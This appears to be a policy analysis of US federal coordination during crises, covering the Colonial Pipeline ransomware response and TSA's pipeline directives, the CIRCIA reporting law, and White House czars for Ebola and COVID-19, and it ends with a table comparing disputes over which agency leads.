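The Colonial Pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey. In 2021 it moved more than 100 million gallons a day, nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. Early on May 7 of that year, a ransom demand appeared in the company's control room. Criminals had used ransomware to encrypt files on its business computers. Colonial could not tell whether they had also reached the separate computers that run the pipeline, so the control room supervisor shut the pipeline down.

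Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, described the next few days at a June 2021 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). He said the whole system had stopped only once before, for a couple of hours at the start of 2000.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 29 | Intruder logs in through an old remote-access account, the earliest known sign of the attack |
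| May 7 | Ransom demand and shutdown; Colonial calls the FBI and decides that evening to negotiate |
| May 8 | Colonial announces the shutdown and pays 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million |
| May 10 | White House says the Department of Energy is leading the response |
| May 12 | Pipeline begins to restart in the afternoon |
| May 13 | Colonial says the entire system is running but needs several days to return to normal |
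| June 7 | Justice Department announces that it has recovered 63.7 bitcoin, by then worth $2.3 million |

The shutdown caused local shortages of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel, according to *Cybersecurity Policy Responses to the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack* (Wood, 2023). Panic buying across the Southeast emptied some filling stations and helped push up prices. Blount told senators that people had filled garbage bags with gasoline and fought in line at the pumps.

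### Six agencies with a claim

Pipelines belong to two critical infrastructure sectors, energy and transportation. The Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the energy sector. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Transportation share responsibility for the transportation sector, according to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024).

In 1998 President Clinton gave the Department of Transportation the lead for both pipeline security and pipeline safety. Congress moved security to the new TSA in 2001 and then moved TSA to DHS, but it left safety with the Department of Transportation. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021) is the source for this history and most of the claims below.

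| Agency | Basis of its claim | Part in the response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSA | Laws of 2001 and 2007 on transportation security | Briefed other pipeline operators with CISA and the safety regulator |
| DOE | 2015 law making it the lead department for energy security | Coordinated the work on fuel supply and the restart |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, in the Department of Transportation | Pipeline safety laws of 1968 and 1979 | Relaxed staff qualification rules for the restart |
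| CISA | Asset response under PPD-41 | Warned other companies |
| FBI | Threat response under PPD-41 | Investigated the attackers |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Economic regulation of pipelines | Stood ready to order priority shipments |

FERC sets mandatory cybersecurity rules for the high-voltage electric grid, but it had no such power over pipelines. TSA had that power but had never used it to issue a binding rule.

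These roles were mostly compatible as written, but the agencies' shared procedures were out of date. In 2010, TSA published a plan for pipeline security incidents that set out what TSA and the Department of Transportation would each do. GAO found in 2019 that TSA had never updated the plan, and TSA still had not finished the update when Colonial shut down.

### How CISA found out

Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office within hours of discovering the attack. That office referred the company to colleagues in San Francisco who specialized in DarkSide, the criminal group the FBI blamed for the attack (Breaking Defense, 2021). The FBI arranged a conference call for later that day and invited CISA, which joined soon after noon.

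Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators the following week that Colonial "did not contact CISA directly" (Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues, 2021, *Biden officials privately frustrated with Colonial Pipeline's weak security*). Senator Rob Portman recalled that Wales had also doubted the company would ever have called CISA if the FBI had not. Blount said he was disappointed to hear this. The FBI had told Colonial that morning that it would bring in CISA, and he thought a second call would have wasted time.

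The indirect route delayed CISA by a few hours at most, but technical information took much longer to arrive. On May 11 Eric Goldstein, who ran CISA's cybersecurity division, said that Colonial had not yet told the government which weakness the hackers had used. The company's contractor was still investigating. *Pipeline hack exposes federal holes in U.S. cyber oversight* (Behr and Vasquez, 2021) reports that Colonial gave DHS some "indicators of compromise" late on May 12, more than five days after the attack. These are traces of an intrusion, such as internet addresses, that other companies can look for on their own networks.

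Wales said the delay mattered because another company might already have the same ransomware on its network, not yet activated by the attackers. Even a two-day delay could keep that company from finding it in time.

Blount, however, said Colonial had given the FBI and CISA many such indicators during the week, and that the FBI had started collecting data on the first day. Both accounts could be true if the FBI had material that CISA had not yet seen. Blount also said CISA's warnings used evidence the FBI was "comfortable seeing released to the public", so investigators were apparently deciding what other companies could learn, much as they had with the anthrax letters.

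The consequences were probably smaller this time. The FBI already knew DarkSide's software from other cases, and by May 11 it had sent infrastructure companies an alert with indicators and advice. Wales described a risk to other companies but did not identify a loss caused by the delay.

### Why the Department of Energy led

By the end of the first weekend, a White House official was telling reporters that DOE led the federal response. Liz Sherwood-Randall, a deputy national security adviser, confirmed this at a briefing on May 10, according to Nextgov's *Energy Department Leading White House Interagency Response to Pipeline Attack*. The Congressional Research Service explained that DOE was chosen because the incident affected energy supplies. The White House therefore chose a lead agency within about three days, based on the harm the attack was causing rather than on its cause.

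The agencies formed no Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG) because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the attack had affected only one company. That reason does not fit PPD-41 very well, since the directive's test is the likely harm, not the number of victims. If Colonial was on the Secretary of Homeland Security's list of companies where a cyber incident could be catastrophic, a significant attack on it would have required a UCG. The government does not publish the list, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials departed from the rule.

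The lack of a Unified Coordination Group (UCG) probably did little harm, because the White House had assembled a broader group. The White House (2021) listed its members on May 11, including the FBI, CISA, DOE, FERC, the EPA, the Treasury and the Departments of Defense and Transportation. A UCG would have suited a fuel shortage less well, because DOE would normally have been a supporting member beside the three cyber leads.

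TSA had the most authority over Colonial's security but played only a minor part in the response to the attack. Sherwood-Randall did not name TSA when she listed the agencies on May 10, and the White House list of May 11 included DHS and CISA but not TSA. Neither statement gave a reason, but the most likely one is that TSA had no powers over fuel supply and very few cybersecurity specialists. TSA did take part in the call to other pipeline operators, and when Senator Tom Carper named it among the agencies that oversee pipelines, Blount replied that all of them had been at DOE's virtual table.

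DOE could not order the others to do anything. Each used its own powers:

- The EPA, after assessing the shortage with DOE, let stations in three states and the District of Columbia sell fuel that did not meet clean-air rules.
- The Department of Transportation let drivers carrying fuel in 18 states and the District work longer hours. Its pipeline safety regulator told Colonial it would not penalize the company for using less qualified staff to run parts of the line by hand.
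- DHS approved two waivers of the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between US ports for American vessels, after the Department of Transportation had surveyed the available ships.
- FERC prepared to order Colonial to send fuel first to the places that needed it most, if a shipper asked.

Blount praised the arrangement. On the day of the attack, Colonial began by calling its regulators one at a time, but it could soon brief them all through DOE. The FBI and CISA handled the investigation separately. Blount had reasons to be polite to the government that week, since the Justice Department had just recovered much of the ransom Colonial had paid. Still, a company in trouble benefits from giving one daily briefing instead of half a dozen, and no agency seems to have disputed DOE's role.

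The federal response achieved less than the praise suggests. Wood notes that shipments by truck and rail were slow to organize, and the pipeline was running again a day after the White House published its list of measures. The length of the shutdown depended mainly on how soon Colonial could trust its computers.

### What Colonial decided for itself

No official took part in Colonial's decision to stop the pipeline on May 7. The ransomware had encrypted only business systems, but the company did not yet know whether the attackers had gone further. It had reason to worry, because in February 2020 CISA had reported an attack that spread from a natural gas facility's business network to its control equipment and closed a pipeline for two days. By June, Colonial's contractor, the security firm Mandiant, had found no evidence that the attackers had gone beyond the business systems.

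Colonial also had to rule out a physical attack, so employees drove more than 29,000 miles along the line looking for damage. Others read pressure gauges by hand, which let the company keep the pipeline under pressure and restart it sooner.

Whether to pay the ransom was also Colonial's decision. The FBI and CISA advise victims not to pay, because payments encourage more attacks. Blount knew this, though he did not think the FBI had discussed a ransom with his staff on the first day. Anne Neuberger, the White House cyber adviser, declined to say publicly whether Colonial should pay and acknowledged that companies without backups are in a difficult position. Colonial's emergency plan had no guidance on ransoms.

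Blount decided to pay because he did not yet know how much of the network the attackers had damaged and wanted every available means of restoring it. How much the payment helped is unclear. He said the attackers' decryption tool worked but was "not a perfect tool". Colonial turned out to have good backups, although Mandiant needed days to check them. A month later, the company was still restoring seven finance systems.

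Colonial also turned down the government's offers to help repair its network. Neuberger said the company considered its own contractors adequate. Officials could therefore coordinate almost everything outside the company, but they depended on Colonial to learn how the attackers had got in and when the fuel would flow, the two facts they most needed. According to Cohen and colleagues, some officials were privately frustrated with Colonial's weak security.

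### TSA's oversight before the attack

The division of labor among the agencies mostly worked. CISA received technical evidence too slowly, but there is no sign that a dispute among agencies kept the pipeline closed. The government failed more seriously before the shutdown, in its oversight of pipeline security.

TSA relied on voluntary guidelines for almost two decades. As early as 2008, the Department of Transportation's inspector general warned that they were unenforceable. TSA and the industry defended them by arguing that threats changed faster than the government could write rules.

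TSA's pipeline security guidance was voluntary, but the agency still needed staff to check whether companies followed it. GAO found in 2018 that TSA's pipeline security staff had fallen from the equivalent of 14 full-time employees in 2013 to one in 2014, and had recovered only to six by 2018. In February 2019 there were five, and none had specific cybersecurity expertise. For more than five years, TSA had also not tracked whether companies acted on its recommendations. Its definition of a critical facility was so unclear that some of the highest-risk pipeline operators had not identified any of their facilities as critical.

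TSA's reviews were voluntary, so a company could also avoid them. In June 2021, two members of the House asked Blount why Colonial had denied TSA's repeated attempts to schedule reviews, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The day before, he had told senators that Colonial took part in every government exercise and security screening it could. His statement is hard to reconcile with the House members' account, unless Colonial did not consider postponing a review to be refusing it.

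Better oversight might not have prevented this attack. The intruder used an employee's password for an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. Colonial normally required one, but Blount said this account was not supposed to be in use and that testers had not found it when they tried to break into the network. A rule requiring two proofs would have helped only if somebody had found the account. A thorough inspection might have found it, but TSA did not have the staff to carry out many.

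### Whether to move the job to DOE

In 2018, two FERC commissioners, Democrat Richard Glick and Republican Neil Chatterjee, argued that Congress should move pipeline security from TSA to an agency that "fully comprehends the energy sector" and has enough resources. They proposed DOE. *Pipeline hack roils U.S. energy* (Vasquez, 2021) reported that Chatterjee repeated the argument soon after Colonial announced the attack. Senator Ed Markey called TSA "understaffed" and "underprepared".

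TSA replied that it had worked in partnership with pipeline owners and other agencies, and that CISA and the Idaho National Laboratory were helping to train its staff. It also said it had expanded its pipeline staff from six positions to 34. Some of those positions were still vacant in June, and only six were for cybersecurity specialists. Leslie Gordon of GAO said that hiring was not enough and that TSA had to close "competency gaps". In a workforce assessment finished that May, TSA acknowledged that it lacked qualified cybersecurity staff.

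Moving pipeline security from TSA to DOE would have put one department in charge of both preventing an attack on a pipeline and managing the fuel shortage afterward. DOE would have known the companies better in an emergency, and it would have had more reason to enforce rules because it would have had to deal with the consequences. Others preferred the Department of Transportation, whose safety inspectors already knew the pipelines. Supporters of TSA pointed to its new staff and its work with CISA.

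Keeping the regulator and the response lead separate also has some merit. Colonial could talk openly to DOE during the crisis partly because DOE was not going to fine it for a weak password policy. Moving pipeline security out of TSA would also not have produced more pipeline security experts in 2021, when the government most needed them. Congress considered some bills that would have moved the role and others that would have kept it at TSA. TSA kept it and began using the powers it already had.

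### TSA's directives

TSA can issue a security directive immediately, without public notice or comment, if it decides that transportation security requires one. It issued its first for pipelines on May 27, 2021, twenty days after the attack. Owners of the most critical pipelines had to:

1. report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours;
2. name a cybersecurity coordinator;
3. compare their defenses with TSA's guidelines and report any gaps, with a plan to fix them, within 30 days.

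TSA said every company covered by the directive submitted the assessment. The reporting rule required companies to do what Colonial had largely done already through the FBI. Blount said Colonial's actions from May 7 had matched the new standards almost exactly.

The second directive, announced on July 20, went much further. It required companies to adopt specific protections against ransomware, write a recovery plan and review the design of their networks. TSA kept most of the details secret for security reasons.

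Industry groups had opposed mandatory rules even before TSA wrote these. Suzanne Lemieux of the American Petroleum Institute thought it was too early to regulate because nobody yet knew what had happened at Colonial. Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association argued that companies treat guidelines as a minimum but mandates as the most they need to do, and that attackers would make any mandate obsolete. Glick disagreed, because electric utilities already followed mandatory standards. Paul Stockton, a former Pentagon official, accepted that such standards are slow to develop but said they give every operator a minimum to meet and exceed.

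After the July directive, companies complained that it was too prescriptive and that TSA had skipped the normal process for consulting them. Oil and gas groups also said the rules ignored differences in how pipelines work and use technology, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*. This objection was fair, because a rule written for office computers can cause trouble on control equipment that a company cannot easily switch off to update. TSA had allowed companies to propose alternatives, and in 2022 it rewrote the directive to specify results more than methods. That year it also gave companies more time to report incidents and promised a formal rulemaking, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *TSA revises pipeline cybersecurity directives at one-year mark, plans formal rulemaking*.

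The directives expire after a year unless TSA renews them, which it has done repeatedly. A version of the second took effect on May 3, 2025, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a guide from the security company Dragos. TSA later asked the White House budget office to approve the paperwork for continuing those requirements, in the notice *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review*. Comments were due in February 2026, and TSA expected about 100 companies a year to respond to the information collection, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*. It is unclear whether TSA renewed the directives again in 2026 or replaced them with a permanent rule.

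### The 2022 reporting law

TSA's directives covered only pipelines it considered critical. Congress went further in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which President Biden signed on March 15, 2022. Once CISA's rule takes effect, covered organizations across all 16 infrastructure sectors will have to report incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The draft rule CISA published in April 2024 would cover about 316,000 organizations, including most companies in those sectors too large to count as small businesses.

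CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing the rule, then its own target of May 2026. It postponed that spring's planned meetings with industry until June because DHS ran out of appropriated money, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA missed the September target too. It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, MeriTalk reported, and the review was still under way in November. According to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law.

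Some of the delay came from companies' objections. They told CISA that the draft covered too much, cost too much and duplicated reports they already made to other agencies. The law partly addresses these objections by allowing a report to another agency to count if that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA.

If CIRCIA had been in force in 2021, CISA would not have learned of the attack any sooner, because the FBI told it the same day. But Colonial would have had to disclose the ransom by May 9 and report the attack by May 10, two days before it handed over its technical evidence. The initial attack report might not have contained much, since Mandiant was still investigating, but Colonial would have had to update it as it learned more. CISA could also have demanded information by subpoena, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). The law would make a larger difference if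 a company contacted no one after an attack. It gives CISA no say in whether a company shuts down or pays a ransom.

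## Appointed crisis czars from Ebola to COVID-19

During the cyber incidents of 2021, Anne Neuberger pressed the agencies for progress as part of her existing White House job. For some larger crises, presidents have appointed someone to do this full time. Journalists call such a person a czar, though the job carries far less power than the word suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* explains that political scientists generally use the term for White House policy coordination or for an appointee's intense focus on one very large problem.

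A czar's main asset is access to the president. Departments will usually attend a meeting the czar calls, because the czar can tell the president who is holding things up. But a czar usually cannot give orders and has only enough budget for a small staff. If a hospital needs to dispose of infected waste and the Department of Transportation will not let trucks carry it, a czar can have the health and transportation secretaries on the phone within an hour, but the Transportation Department still has to issue the permit.

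According to Law & Liberty's *All the President's Czars*, the political scientist Richard Neustadt described presidential power as the power to persuade, while more recent scholars stress the president's power to command through executive orders. A czar can draw on the president's influence to persuade people but needs the president's signature to command them.

### The quarrels over Ebola

In 2014 an epidemic of Ebola, an often fatal disease that spreads through contact with body fluids, was growing in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. On September 30 the CDC confirmed that Thomas Eric Duncan, who had flown from Liberia to Dallas, had the disease. A Dallas hospital had sent him home a few days earlier. He died on October 8, and two of his nurses fell ill.

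The Public Health Service Act puts the HHS secretary in charge of the government's medical and public health work during a health emergency. But the law did not give HHS control of the borders, foreign aid or the troops President Obama was sending to Liberia. The CDC could only advise hospitals on infection control, and states had most of the power to quarantine people within their borders.

Each of these limits led to a dispute. Nurses complained that the CDC's advice on protective clothing left skin exposed. One of the infected nurses told the CDC that her temperature was slightly raised, and nobody there stopped her from taking a flight. Many members of Congress wanted to bar travelers from the three countries. Obama and the CDC replied that a ban would encourage people to hide where they had been and make it harder to send health workers.

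On October 17 Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents, to coordinate the response. Klain's job was to get departments to work together, and the government already employed plenty of Ebola specialists, so Republicans' objection that he had no medical background was weak. He formally reported to the homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, and the national security adviser, Susan Rice, rather than directly to the president.

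### What Klain changed

By the time Klain started work on October 22, the agencies had announced several of the most important changes. On October 20, the CDC told hospitals that staff should leave no skin exposed and that a trained observer should watch them put on and remove protective clothing. The next day, DHS required travelers from the three countries to arrive through one of five airports that screened them. On Klain's first day, the CDC announced that health departments would monitor these travelers for 21 days. His appointment may have sped up these decisions, but he can hardly have led the work behind them.

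Quarantine was a better test of Klain's influence. On October 23, a doctor who had returned from Guinea tested positive for Ebola in New York. The governors of New York and New Jersey then ordered quarantine for health workers who had treated Ebola patients in West Africa, and New Jersey held a nurse in a tent for about three days even though she tested negative. On October 27, the CDC recommended sorting travelers by risk and not quarantining most returning health workers. Two days later, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel approved 21 days of isolation for troops returning from the region, few of whom had been near a patient. During Klain's first week, the United States had at least three policies for people returning from West Africa. He could argue for the CDC's approach but had no power to overrule the governors or Hagel.

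Other questions stayed open for weeks. In mid-November, Pentagon staff prepared a briefing for an interagency Ebola meeting (Department of Defense, 2014). The department still wanted HHS to help hospitals and states decide, before another case occurred, how to handle infected waste. It also wanted to find out whether France would lead if the outbreak in Mali required a larger international response.

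Klain probably contributed more to the slower work of preparing hospitals and securing money. By early December the government had designated 35 hospitals to treat Ebola patients, up from a handful with special isolation units. That month Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money. Both efforts required federal agencies to agree on what they needed, and the hospital network also required the states' cooperation. A White House coordinator can speed up this kind of work, but agencies could also get help through ordinary channels. At HHS's request, the Pentagon trained 30 doctors, nurses and instructors to assist civilian hospitals, according to the Department of Defense's *National Security Council (NSC) Meeting on Ebola Response* (2014).

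### Whether the appointment explains the improvement

After the New York doctor, nobody else was diagnosed with Ebola in the United States during the epidemic, although one patient flown in for treatment died that November. This is weak evidence that the appointment helped, because Ebola spreads mainly through close contact with people who are visibly ill, and the only people who caught it in the United States were two nurses who had cared for Duncan. Hospitals that had watched the failures in Dallas were also better prepared for the next patient. Public alarm faded after the midterm elections on November 4, when candidates no longer had a reason to keep the subject in the news.

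In Liberia, new cases were already falling when Klain started. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Responding to Global Health Crises* credits an American field team of foreign aid and CDC staff with helping to control the epidemic. The team had deployed five months after the first reported cases and well before Klain's appointment. The final count of 28,616 infections was far below what the CDC's models had suggested was possible, but those models assumed no further action, so the difference is a poor measure of what any one action achieved. Klain's appointment therefore explains little of the improvement in either place. It may partly explain why the United States was better prepared for a second wave of cases, which never came.

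The White House did its own review, a National Security Council study in which 26 departments and agencies took part from February 2015, the month Klain left. The 73-page study made 21 findings and recommendations, according to Christopher Kirchhoff, who wrote it and described it in Al Majalla. He wrote that the people who had responded to Ebola clearly saw that both the American and international systems would risk collapse in a worse outbreak. Klain and Rice oversaw the study, so it was not an independent judgment of Klain, but those who wrote it evidently did not think that appointing him had fixed the system.

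Outside reviewers also found problems that lasted beyond his four months. The Independent Panel on the HHS Ebola Response (2018) saw notable room for improvement in the department's leadership, organization and communication. *Lessons From USAID's Ebola Response* (USAID Office of Inspector General, 2018) concluded that the US foreign aid agency still needed a policy framework for public health emergencies.

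### The changing lead in the COVID-19 response

In 2020 President Trump changed who led the COVID-19 response several times, usually without removing the previous leader. *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn et al., 2022) traces the changes for Congress.

| Date | New arrangement | Who kept a leading role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 29, 2020 | HHS Secretary Alex Azar leads a White House task force | National Security Council staff coordinate it |
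| February 26 | Vice President Mike Pence leads the whole response | Azar remains the task force's chairman |
| March 13 | FEMA coordinates Stafford Act aid | HHS remains overall lead agency |
| March 18–20 | FEMA becomes overall lead agency | HHS leads on public health; the task force oversees the response |
| May–June | HHS takes back the remaining working groups | FEMA keeps a leading role |
| January 20, 2021 | Jeffrey Zients coordinates a new White House team | FEMA keeps a leading role |

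Federal plans called for HHS to lead, but they allowed FEMA to coordinate more of the response, or to lead jointly with HHS, if the virus spread widely. FEMA acknowledged in *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021) that the 2018 pandemic plan did not provide for it to lead the whole response or manage medical supplies for the entire country.

FEMA therefore had little time to prepare. On March 4, two weeks before it took charge, it said it was readying more than 50 teams to help the states, but it was not preparing for a Stafford Act declaration and was not on the White House task force. It also declined to testify to a House subcommittee because it did not think it had much to say.

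The handover created parallel organizations. HHS moved eight task forces, on subjects such as testing and medical supplies, into FEMA's national coordination center. The task forces did not match the center's existing structure, so they worked alongside its teams. FEMA and HHS also formed a Unified Coordination Group to make operational decisions. GAO counted three principals leading this group, but FEMA later counted four.

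FEMA's role was hard to explain in public. On March 19, Folmer and Margolin (2020) reported in *Where has FEMA been during coronavirus response?* that FEMA had been described as the lead coordinating agency "on behalf of HHS" and the White House task force. Three days later, FEMA's administrator, Peter Gaynor, told ABC News that by statute the public health mission belonged to HHS. Both statements were defensible, but a governor looking for ventilators could not have learned from them which agency to call.

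### Birx beside Pence and FEMA

Deborah Birx, a physician who ran the government's global AIDS program, became the White House coronavirus response coordinator at the end of February 2020. She reported directly to Pence, according to Digi24's *SUA transmit un mesaj ferm după noul focar de Ebola*. Her title was similar to Klain's, but she worked alongside a vice president who led the response, a health secretary who chaired the task force and, from March, FEMA, which had its own operations center. She became the task force's main analyst of the data and one of its most visible speakers, while FEMA and HHS controlled the staff and money.

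Pence was in a better position than Birx to settle disputes, because a vice president outranks every cabinet secretary in practice and sees the president regularly. But he had other duties, and Trump often intervened. Birx kept the title of coordinator until Trump left office, but her influence depended on Trump continuing to listen to her. In August 2020 he brought in Scott Atlas, a radiologist who opposed many of the restrictions she recommended. Birx spent much of the rest of the year traveling to the states to advise governors directly.

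### What GAO found

In February 2020, before FEMA took over, GAO recommended clarifying who was responsible for what under the national biodefense strategy, which was still in its early stages.

The confusion was worst over medical supplies. In mid-2020, FEMA began returning responsibility for them to HHS so that FEMA could prepare for hurricanes, but the two agencies had not made clear which tasks were moving. That September, GAO told HHS to work with FEMA to document their roles immediately. States were having trouble tracking the supplies they had requested through the federal government and planning for future needs.

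HHS also had internal disputes. In early 2020 it helped bring home about 1,100 Americans from the Hubei region of China and a cruise ship. The CDC warned against letting people who had tested positive travel with the others, but the HHS office for preparedness and response approved it. GAO described "serious, fundamental coordination challenges", according to Government Executive (2021). In December 2025, the HHS agency now in charge of such returns said the preparedness office had no role in them, but by January 2026 the agency had not shown GAO that the preparedness office agreed.

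The harm caused by the changes in leadership is much harder to estimate. Representative Xochitl Torres Small argued that bringing FEMA in more than six weeks after the task force began had put the agency at a disadvantage. California's emergency director agreed that FEMA had arrived late but praised its staff as highly responsive. Every country was competing for the same masks and test materials in the spring of 2020, so a single leader in place from January would still have faced shortages. A clearer handover would mainly have spared the states some lost requests and duplicated work.

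### Zients and a single White House team

On his first day in office, President Biden created a COVID-19 Response Team under Jeffrey Zients, a businessman and former acting budget director. Like Klain, Zients had experience managing government rather than disease. He reported directly to the president, which Klain had not done in 2014. Klain was now the White House chief of staff. Neither the vice president nor the health secretary had a competing claim to lead the whole response.

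Zients still relied on the agencies' powers. Biden paid for much of the emergency work through the Stafford Act, raising the federal share of eligible costs from 75 to 100 percent. FEMA helped run vaccination sites. Average daily vaccine doses rose from about one million in January 2021 to more than three million in April.

This was probably the most effective use of a czar in the two outbreaks, but 2020 is not a fair comparison. Regulators had authorized the first vaccines in December, the Trump administration had already bought large quantities, and manufacturers were increasing production. Zients had to distribute a product that worked, whereas Birx mostly had to persuade people to stay apart. Despite the clearer leadership, more Americans died of COVID-19 in 2021 than in 2020. GAO (2023) found persistent deficiencies in HHS's ability to lead public health emergencies, including its failure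 to define and practice roles.

### The pandemic office

Presidents have repeatedly set up White House teams during outbreaks and not kept them afterwards. In 2018 Trump disbanded the National Security Council's pandemic unit, though his aides said they had merged its work into other offices. Congress tried to end this cycle in December 2022 by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The office was to advise the president and drive coordination among agencies, according to Daily Intake.

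At its peak in 2024, the office had 15 employees, who wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks and helped finish policies on biological threats. In 2025 the Biden-era staff left, and Gerald Parker, the Trump administration's choice to lead the office, resigned. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the office was empty from the middle of that year. A former White House employee told KVIA that it existed "in name only". The law kept the office in existence but could not make a president staff it or listen to its director.

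Ebola soon renewed interest in the job. On June 2, 2026, during a large outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a House committee that the administration was considering a full-time coordinator. He did not want to "use the term 'Ebola czar'", according to NDTV's *Marco Rubio Says US Considering Naming Official To Run Ebola Response*. Meanwhile, the agencies were meeting daily.

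In early July the White House borrowed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, from HHS to run the pandemic office. It also brought Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 response, back to the National Security Council. Former officials told NOTUS that both were capable but needed a full staff. The White House said that three of its policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. That may be enough for routine policy, but it is less clear which council decides when agencies disagree.

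Brenner had little time to establish herself. On November 30, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that she would become acting FDA commissioner, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). It is unclear who, if anyone, now runs the pandemic office.

A czar does not seem essential for funding a response. KFF's health policy brief *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (July 2026) found that the United States had funded its response at least as quickly as in earlier Ebola outbreaks. According to the brief, the effects of the government's reorganization since 2025, which included closing the foreign aid agency, were unknown.

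### The scholarly arguments for and against czars

*Czars in the White House*, by Vaughn and Villalobos, presents czars as a way for presidents to deal with partisan polarization and the complexity of the federal government. A president can usually appoint one in a day, without waiting for the Senate to confirm a nominee or Congress to reorganize a department. The czar can then follow a problem across departments whose secretaries each see only part of it.

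Czars have a poor record of giving the government one voice, which supporters also hope they will do. Klain rarely appeared in public, and in 2020 Trump, Pence, Birx and several agency heads all spoke about the virus, sometimes contradicting each other. The better argument for a czar is that someone has to settle disputes between agencies. One former official told NOTUS that agencies sometimes struggle to coordinate alone and "somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge". A czar can do this only if the agencies expect the president to back the czar's decisions.

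The main constitutional objection to czars concerns accountability. An essay published by History News Network accepts that czars can improve coordination but argues that they violate the separation of powers, since some make important decisions and the president will not let many of them testify before Congress. This objection is serious for a czar who makes policy but weaker for one who only brokers agreements, because the secretaries who sign the resulting orders can still testify. Even then, Congress may be unable to question the person who knows why they agreed. Vaughn, in *The Contemporary Presidency Reconsidering Presidential Policy Czars*, asks whether czars are the threat critics assume and notes that scholars have not defined the term consistently.

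Critics also say a czar adds another layer. This was true in 2020, when Birx's post came on top of a task force and a vice president, but less true in 2021, because Biden replaced the old structure with one team.

### When a czar helps

The two outbreaks suggest that a czar is most useful when several agencies already have the powers they need but disagree about how to use them together. Klain could help build a network of hospitals because HHS, the states and Congress each controlled part of the solution. He had little effect on quarantine, where governors had their own legal powers and different political interests. A president who wants a czar to direct spending or issue orders has to also appoint that person to a post with the legal authority to do so, as the Bush administration found with Thad Allen after Katrina.

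The president also has to put only one person in charge and keep supporting that person. Zients reported directly to Biden, while Birx shared the work with several people more powerful than she was and then lost influence to a rival adviser. If the president keeps an existing task force or lead agency, the terms of the appointment should specify whose decision prevails when the czar and that body disagree.

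Klain started 22 days after Duncan's diagnosis, and the most urgent changes had to be made before he arrived. A new czar needs at least several days to find staff, learn what the agencies are doing and establish that the president will back his or her decisions. An outbreak that lasts for months allows time for this. In a faster emergency, the president would have to choose the person and settle the terms beforehand, and the office would need staff on duty when the emergency began.

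## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Presidents and Congress have tried six remedies when agencies disagreed about which should lead: appointing a crisis czar, writing a handover rule into law, exchanging liaison officers, appointing one person to two posts, dividing the work by function, and letting the department for the affected sector lead. The value of a remedy depends on how much harm the disputes did, which varied widely across the cases.

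In the table, "strong" means investigators can tie a specific loss to the dispute. "Disputed" means investigators disagree, or something else could explain the loss. "Weak" means nobody has shown much harm.

| Case | Rule in force | Rival claimants | Who broke the tie | How long it took | Link between dispute and harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TWA Flight 800, 1996 | Title 49; PDD-39 | NTSB, FBI | Nobody; the FBI closed its inquiry | 16 months | Strong, but only for lost evidence |
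| September 11, 2001 | Hijacking protocol | FAA and NORAD, with separate chains of command | Bush and Cheney, on the shootdown | About 1 hour 45 minutes after controllers recognized the first hijacking | Disputed |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | PDD-39; 2001 terrorism plan; HHS health powers | FBI, CDC, White House homeland security office | Nobody formally; the FBI took over as signs of a crime grew | 11 days | Disputed |
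| Blackout, 2003 | HSPD-5 | DOE and DHS, without an open dispute | Bush and Chrétien | One day | Weak |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Stafford Act; National Response Plan | PFO and FCO; president and governor over troops | The administration gave Allen both federal posts | Three to five weeks after landfall | Disputed for deaths, strong for the Superdome delay |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Clean Water Act | Coast Guard, Louisiana | Napolitano on the national response, Obama on the berms | Nine days for the national response, longer for the berms | Strong, in money |
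| Ebola, 2014 | Public Health Service Act; state quarantine laws | CDC, governors, Defense Department | Nobody, on quarantine | 17 days from first diagnosis to Klain's appointment | Weak |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic plans; Stafford Act | HHS, FEMA, White House task force | Trump, several times, then Biden | Almost a year | Disputed |
| SolarWinds and Exchange, 2020–21 | PPD-41 | FBI, CISA and ODNI, each with its own function | No open tie; the White House convened them | 3 and 13 days after CISA's emergency orders | Weak |
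| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | PPD-41; energy and pipeline laws | Six agencies, without an open dispute | White House | About three days | Weak |
| Texas floods, 2025 | Stafford Act; 2006 reform act | FEMA, DHS headquarters | Secretary of Homeland Security | More than 72 hours, according to FEMA officials | Weak for deaths, stronger for delayed aid |

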